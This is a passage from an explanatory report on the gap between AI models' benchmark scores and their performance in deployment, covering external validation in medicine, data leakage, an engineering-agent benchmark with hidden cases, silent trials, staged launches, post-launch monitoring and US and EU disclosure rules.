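All three models pass on the benchmark and fail in use, although they rank in the same order on both. A is the best of the three, but the agency would still be wrong to buy it. To pass in use, a model would need a benchmark accuracy of about 86%, which the agency could learn only by testing some models on its own pictures.

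The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Kaggle study, argues that benchmarks are better for ranking models than for measuring what they can do. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The ImageNet results support his view on ranking. A researcher who picked the better of two methods by its ImageNet score was usually right, so the field could advance even though the scores were too high. A correct ranking is less useful to a hospital or photo agency, because its costs depend on how many errors the model makes.

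### Losses at other hospitals

In medicine, the best evidence on the size of the drop comes from radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms both on data like those used in development and on data from elsewhere. Performance was lower on the data from elsewhere for 70 of the algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%. The pneumonia model trained at two hospitals, whose AUC was 0.12 lower in Indiana, would belong to the last group.

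A drop of 0.05 in AUC can matter more than it seems to. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the model puts twice as many pairs of patients in the wrong order.

Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found that scores fell by an average of 6% in the 77 studies that allowed a comparison. The results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. The two reviews therefore agree fairly well that most models score lower at a new site and that between a fifth and a quarter score much lower. Both probably understate the losses, because developers who expect a poor result at another site have little incentive to test there or publish the result.

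It is also hard to tell in advance which models' scores will drop most. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and a voice-recording model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A third model, which relied on movement or handwriting, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82%, but this fell to between 38% and 65% on people whose language was missing from the training data.

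An average can hide this variation. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 92% in 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in nine with external ones. These averages are close, though the two groups consist of different models. But the review's 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new external study would probably fall, runs from 32% to 99%, so the average gives a hospital little assurance that a model it installs will perform well.

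### Data leakage across the sciences

Some scores fall at a new site because they were never valid at the original one. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected surveys in which researchers had found data leakage in their own fields, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024.

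Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" broadly, for three kinds of error: the training and test data are not properly separated, the model uses inputs it should not have, or the test cases do not represent the population the paper makes claims about. The first kind can be hard to spot. Suppose researchers have data on 10,000 genes from 100 patients, and none of the genes has anything to do with the disease. About ten genes will still show a link to the disease so strong that any one gene would show it by chance only once in 1,000 tries. If the researchers pick these ten using all 100 patients, then train a model on 80 and test it on the other 20, the model will tend to beat chance because they also used the test patients' data to pick the genes.

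For 20 of the 41 surveys on the list, both the number of papers examined and the number affected are available. These 20 surveys found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One survey, of research on predicting court decisions and similar legal questions, accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. Rates in individual surveys range from 15% to 100%. The surveys are not a random sample, since researchers may look for leakage where they already suspect it. The total of 648 is still probably far too low, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, because in many fields nobody has looked systematically.

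Leakage can also distort the ranking of models. Four prominent papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex machine-learning models outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the papers' errors, the advantage largely disappeared in every case.

### Engineering agents and hidden cases

Most of these studies concern models that classify images or patients, but *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) measured a similar drop for current AI agents. Experts recruited by the company Mercor wrote 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. An agent has 4 to 18 hours for each task and usually receives some example cases to work with. The graders run its solution on hidden cases. SWE-bench also hides its tests, but OWE-Bench scores the same solution on both the example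 and hidden cases, which shows how far the score drops between them. A score of 0 is the agent's starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

Fourteen models attempted every task eight times. On the 21 tasks where a comparison was possible, they scored on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases they had been given. The three strongest models scored 64 on the given cases and 48 on the hidden ones.

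Cole and colleagues also gave each model the log of its own work and asked it to forecast both scores. The gap between the forecast scores was 5.5 points, less than a third of the actual gap. The size of the error depended on how the two sets of cases differed.

| Example cases compared with hidden cases | Average gap | Share of the gap that agents expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points | About a fifth |
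| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points | About half |
| Different by design | 23.8 points | About a quarter |

The researchers gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to test every change against the example cases. These agents kept their old solution more often but scored no higher than the others, probably because the same few examples could not show what the solution lacked.

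The models' ranking again held up much better than their scores. The rankings of the 14 models on the example cases and on the hidden cases had a correlation of 0.96. The exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases and ranked eighth, but would have ranked fifth if graded on the examples. In one task, agents had to make computer models of machine parts from drawings. Argon's best attempt reproduced both example parts shown in the paper perfectly, but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts.

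Cole and colleagues call the difference a "deployment gap", but the hidden cases are still part of a test. The gap in actual use could be larger, because customers may bring problems that no test author anticipated. It could be smaller on routine work, because the researchers kept only 26 of roughly 400 candidate tasks and rejected those that were too easy for current models. On five of the nine tasks with similar example and hidden cases, the gap was at most about three points.

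### Claims about a deployed system

All of these comparisons test a model or its output without the people who will use it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such tests can't support claims about whether a deployed system behaves as people intend. They write its behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

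where M is the model, S is the software around it, such as its instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises them. For example, two clinics might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. At one, the software passes on the model's first answer. At the other, it makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. A test of the model alone gives both clinics the same score, although one system is clearly safer.

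The reasoning is sound, but it does not show how large the differences usually are. If S and C mattered little, or helped every model equally, a buyer could still rely on the ranking. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with three leading models and four sets of instructions, which produced 180 conversations. The set that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

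An effect this uneven can reverse a ranking. If model X scores 60 and model Y scores 70 without the instructions, and the instructions add 30 points to X and nothing to Y, X ends up 20 points ahead. Existing benchmarks would not reveal this difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 of them, and none scored whether a model's answers help the user check those answers.

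## Checking a reported score before and after launch

A deployer with a reported score can check it in five steps. Each step brings the test closer to actual use, and few organisations have the resources to do all five thoroughly.

| Step | Faults it can reveal | Faults it will miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask what the score counted, and on whom | Wrong population, label or unit of analysis | Anything the developer did not record or disclose |
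| Rescore on local cases | Different patients or customers, an unsuitable threshold | Faults in the live data, people's reactions |
| Silent trial | Late or missing inputs, changed file formats | People's reactions |
| Launch in stages | Ignored alerts, misread advice, extra work | Rare or slow harms |
| Monitor | Later changes in inputs, users or outcomes | True accuracy, once people act on the output |

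### Asking what the score counted

Documents alone can answer many of these questions, as the published test results for Workado's AI-text detector did.

Raman and colleagues propose a standard form for this, the BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's designers state who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the exchange runs over several messages, who makes the final decision and which outcome counts. The deployer then notes whether each answer holds in its own setting. As an example, Raman and colleagues fill in a card for the test in which the Oxford researchers gave chatbots complete medical scenarios. None of the five answers fully holds for members of the public who describe their own symptoms. A deployer could have learned from the card that there was a gap, but not how large it was. Nobody has yet tested whether such cards improve decisions.

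Ganhotra wants every coding leaderboard score to come with an audit trail. It would report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a score for that part. The two scores can differ considerably. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks that found a 32% to 62.5% gap in scores between the problems most similar to the models' training data and those least similar to it.

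Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contained or how it was vetted. A buyer can only compare that figure with OpenAI's figure for its previous model. If a benchmark's designers publish an audit trail, the list of hidden requirements may end up in the training data of later models. But they could publish the number and kinds of flaws without giving away the answers.

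### Local cases and how many a test needs

The next step is to run the model on the deployer's own past cases. If a model finds a share s of n true cases, the 95% margin of error on its sensitivity is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

With 100 true cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be from 72% to 88%. If 3% of patients have the condition, collecting 100 cases takes about 3,300 patients. That rate is realistic for sepsis, which occurred in 3.3% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues studied. The table applies this to a small hospital with 1,500 admissions a year.

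| True cases | Patients needed | Margin on a sensitivity of 80% | Time to collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 670 | 18 points | 5 months |
| 50 | 1,700 | 11 points | 13 months |
| 100 | 3,300 | 8 points | 2.2 years |
| 400 | 13,300 | 4 points | 9 years |

The hospital can save time by using old records, and it doesn't need to review all 3,300. It could take every recorded case and a random sample of 500 other patients, which would be enough to estimate a specificity of 90% with a margin of error under 3 points. It would then have to calculate the PPV using the real prevalence of 3%, not the share of cases in its sample. But old records reflect past practice, and if doctors overlooked some cases, the recorded cases leave out the patients for whom a warning would have been most useful.

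Even a small test can reveal a large shortfall. If the model's sensitivity is 80%, as the vendor promises, the chance that it finds 10 or fewer of the first 20 true cases is only about 0.3%. The hospital can also measure the alert burden fairly quickly, because it needs to check only the alerts. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 1,000 patients would produce about 121 alerts, of which 24 would be correct, giving a PPV of 20%, give or take 7 percentage points.

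A small firm looking for something rarer needs more data. If one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, the firm needs 20,000 invoices to find 100 frauds, and it has to check some invoices that the model passed as well as those that it flagged. A firm testing a customer-service chatbot needs less data because every question counts as a case. It can grade the answers to 100 real questions in a few days and get the same 8-point margin.

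Local tests of sepsis prediction have shown that hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Local tests can also show how much time staff would have to act on an alert, which the AUC does not measure. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Emory had a higher AUC than Michigan, but its correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before sepsis, compared with 7.3 hours at Michigan. Patients at Emory tended to develop sepsis sooner after arriving, which left less time for a warning.

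### A silent trial on live cases

A silent trial runs the model on live cases without showing its output to the people who would act on it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how one helped researchers fix a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys that the clinic examined between August and December 2020. It flagged every one of those kidneys, including the 387 without a blockage.

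The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to 0.85. A test on the stored images would not have revealed this fault, because the model worked well on those.

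The researchers had used these same kidneys to find the fault, so 0.85 may be too high. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model raised about four false alarms for each correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a doctor does after an alert, which the trial could not test because no doctor received one.

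Other hospitals have used the method to prepare for a launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system that first ran in "shadow mode". The results helped the team choose the system's settings and write its safety documents.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that how long a silent trial must last depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a model predicts death within six months, nobody can fully score its first day of predictions until six months later. Silent trials also have no standard method. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. Project CANAIRI is drafting guidance. Its lead,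 Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the Toronto study, told mivision that silent trials should ideally become mandatory for medical AI.

### Staged evaluation and staged launch

To learn how people respond to a model, a deployer has to show them its output. Raman and colleagues propose a staged evaluation that does this before the full launch. The deployer first compares the BenchmarkCard with its own setting. It then collects a sample of real conversations, measures how far performance falls, and improves the model until the drop is acceptably small. Next, it ranks its remaining assumptions, which concern what people do with the answers. For each important assumption, it looks for existing evidence and, if there is none, runs a behavioural study or a randomised trial.

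By their analysis of the Oxford trial, the conversations alone would have revealed about half of the lost accuracy. They suggest that a deployer can sometimes make an assumption hold by changing the setting, for example by sending patients reminders to follow the model's advice. This would have been a poor remedy in the Oxford trial, because the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time even when tested alone.

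The procedure is sensible but untried, since Raman and colleagues applied it to a trial that was already over. They also exempt coding because they consider its tests representative of actual use. That seems too generous, since many patches that passed the SWE-bench tests did not pass the maintainers' review.

A staged launch tests more because the model begins to affect real decisions. The deployer starts with one ward or a small share of users and gives a named person the authority to stop the launch. If the deployer picks the first wards at random, it can compare them with the others. The Swedish mammography trial compared randomly assigned groups and counted cancers that appeared after screening, which no test on stored images could have done. In Thailand, researchers who watched nurses use the eye-screening software changed the rules for rejected photographs during the study.

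The first stage can't rule out rare harms. If none of 300 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. Agreeing beforehand on what would stop the launch also helps. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company had no rule for weighing those doubts against good numbers from users.

### Monitoring a model that changes what happens

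Conditions change after launch, so a deployer has to keep checking. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists things to track, including the model's inputs, its outputs and patient outcomes. A change in the inputs shows up quickly but may be harmless. Outcomes matter more, but a hospital may learn them late or not at all.

One US cancer centre uses a model to predict which patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. According to *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, staff watch "leading indicators" of how well the model is working before the 30 days are up, then check its accuracy once the outcomes are known. The model performed consistently on live data. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt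 and retire models in routine practice.

Accuracy becomes hard to interpret once people act on a model's output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff prevent half of the flagged cases | Staff prevent three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 20 |
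| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded PPV | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The model makes the same predictions in every column. But each deterioration that staff prevent is recorded as a false alarm, so the model's measured performance falls as staff prevent more of them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found this pattern when they simulated effective treatment on data from a published hospital model. A hospital that relies on these figures may switch off a useful model. If it instead retrains the model on these records, the new version may learn that patients with the warning signs are safe, when they were safe because somebody treated them.

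The hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, so that the alerts don't affect the result. But staff who rely on the alerts may object to leaving some patients without them. Tracking deaths or complications avoids that problem, but these can fall for reasons unrelated to the model, or stay the same because staff ignore an accurate model.

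Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. In the middle column, staff prevented 40 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, or 0.04 per patient, and the model flagged a share of 0.2. The true PPV is then

0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.40

The correction worked well in simulations, but hospitals do not record how many harms they prevented. They have to estimate this number from the effect of the treatment, which requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. If the model influences staff only through its alerts, the share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction. That share is 97.5% in all three columns.

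A prediction can also bring about its own outcome. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it helped most. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

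| | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After, only slow tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The AUC has gone up even though twenty more patients have died. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that such an error can persist. If doctors withhold a treatment from a group with a poor predicted outcome, they will not notice when the treatment has improved enough to be worthwhile for that group.

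van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rising AUC after launch can mean either harm or benefit, depending on who received the treatment before and whom the model now selects for it. Their proof covers a simple case in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. They also examine calibration, which means that among patients given a 20% risk, for instance, about 20% have the event. If a model is well calibrated both before launch and while doctors act on it, they argue, it is useless for decisions, because acting on it has not changed the outcome. A hospital might still benefit if the model let it drop a burdensome treatment that made no difference to that outcome. But stable accuracy is clearly not enough to show that a model helps.

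Comparing products requires further care, as with the crash reports for self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract" that specifies the outcome, the amount of use, the conditions and the comparison before anyone treats operating data as evidence.

### Legal duties to test and disclose

A US disclosure requirement for predictive tools in patient-record software is about to end. Since January 2025, federally certified software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including the data behind it, how its developer validated it and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. HTI-5, a rule published on 28 October 2026 by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, removes these requirements. It takes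 effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

The office justified the removal partly by saying that the disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It also wanted to reduce costs. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that the proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 each. But that estimate was for removing 34 of 60 certification requirements, and the final version removes 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Removing the disclosure duty alone would therefore save much less. The argument about utility is also incomplete, because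 a buyer can use the information to reject a model before any clinician sees it. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, although small hospitals have less bargaining power.

The US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress that hospitals and developers should monitor models, but as of January 2026 they had not specified how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Many health systems also lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

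The EU AI Act of 2024 requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to state each system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor it after sale. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them too. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so a deployer needs to check which date now applies to its system.

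### Cost, delay and benefits forgone

The most common objection to this testing is its cost. Raman and colleagues reply that a few samples from the deployer's setting are enough to test many assumptions, and that most of the expense comes at the start. Their claim about sample size is plausible for a chatbot, where 100 graded conversations would reveal a 12-point drop, the size they attribute to patients' wording. It is too optimistic for rare conditions, as the sample sizes above show. Small hospitals could pool their cases, but the pooled result may hide a problem at one of them.

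Testing also takes time, and patients may miss out on a good model in the meantime. Suppose a model prevents ten serious harms a year if it works and causes ten a year if it is faulty. If it works, a six-month silent trial means that five harms occur that the model would have prevented. If it is faulty and the hospital launches it at once, it causes harm until somebody notices. If noticing takes three years, the trial is worth the delay when the chance of a fault is above one in seven. If good monitoring would reveal the fault within three months, the chance would have to be above two in three.

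Three years is plausible, since Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and the first independent validation appeared in 2021. But by the same calculation, a deployer with reliable monitoring and an easy way to switch a model off can reasonably test less beforehand, particularly if current care is poor. Delaying a launch does not always mean losing benefits. The Toronto team's model was useless on the clinic's new images until the silent trial exposed the file-format problem.

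Randomised trials are the most expensive check, and few deployers can run one for every model. *AI as an intervention* suggests first using a silent trial to measure an earlier result linked to the outcome that matters. A hospital could then run randomised trials only on the models that pass.
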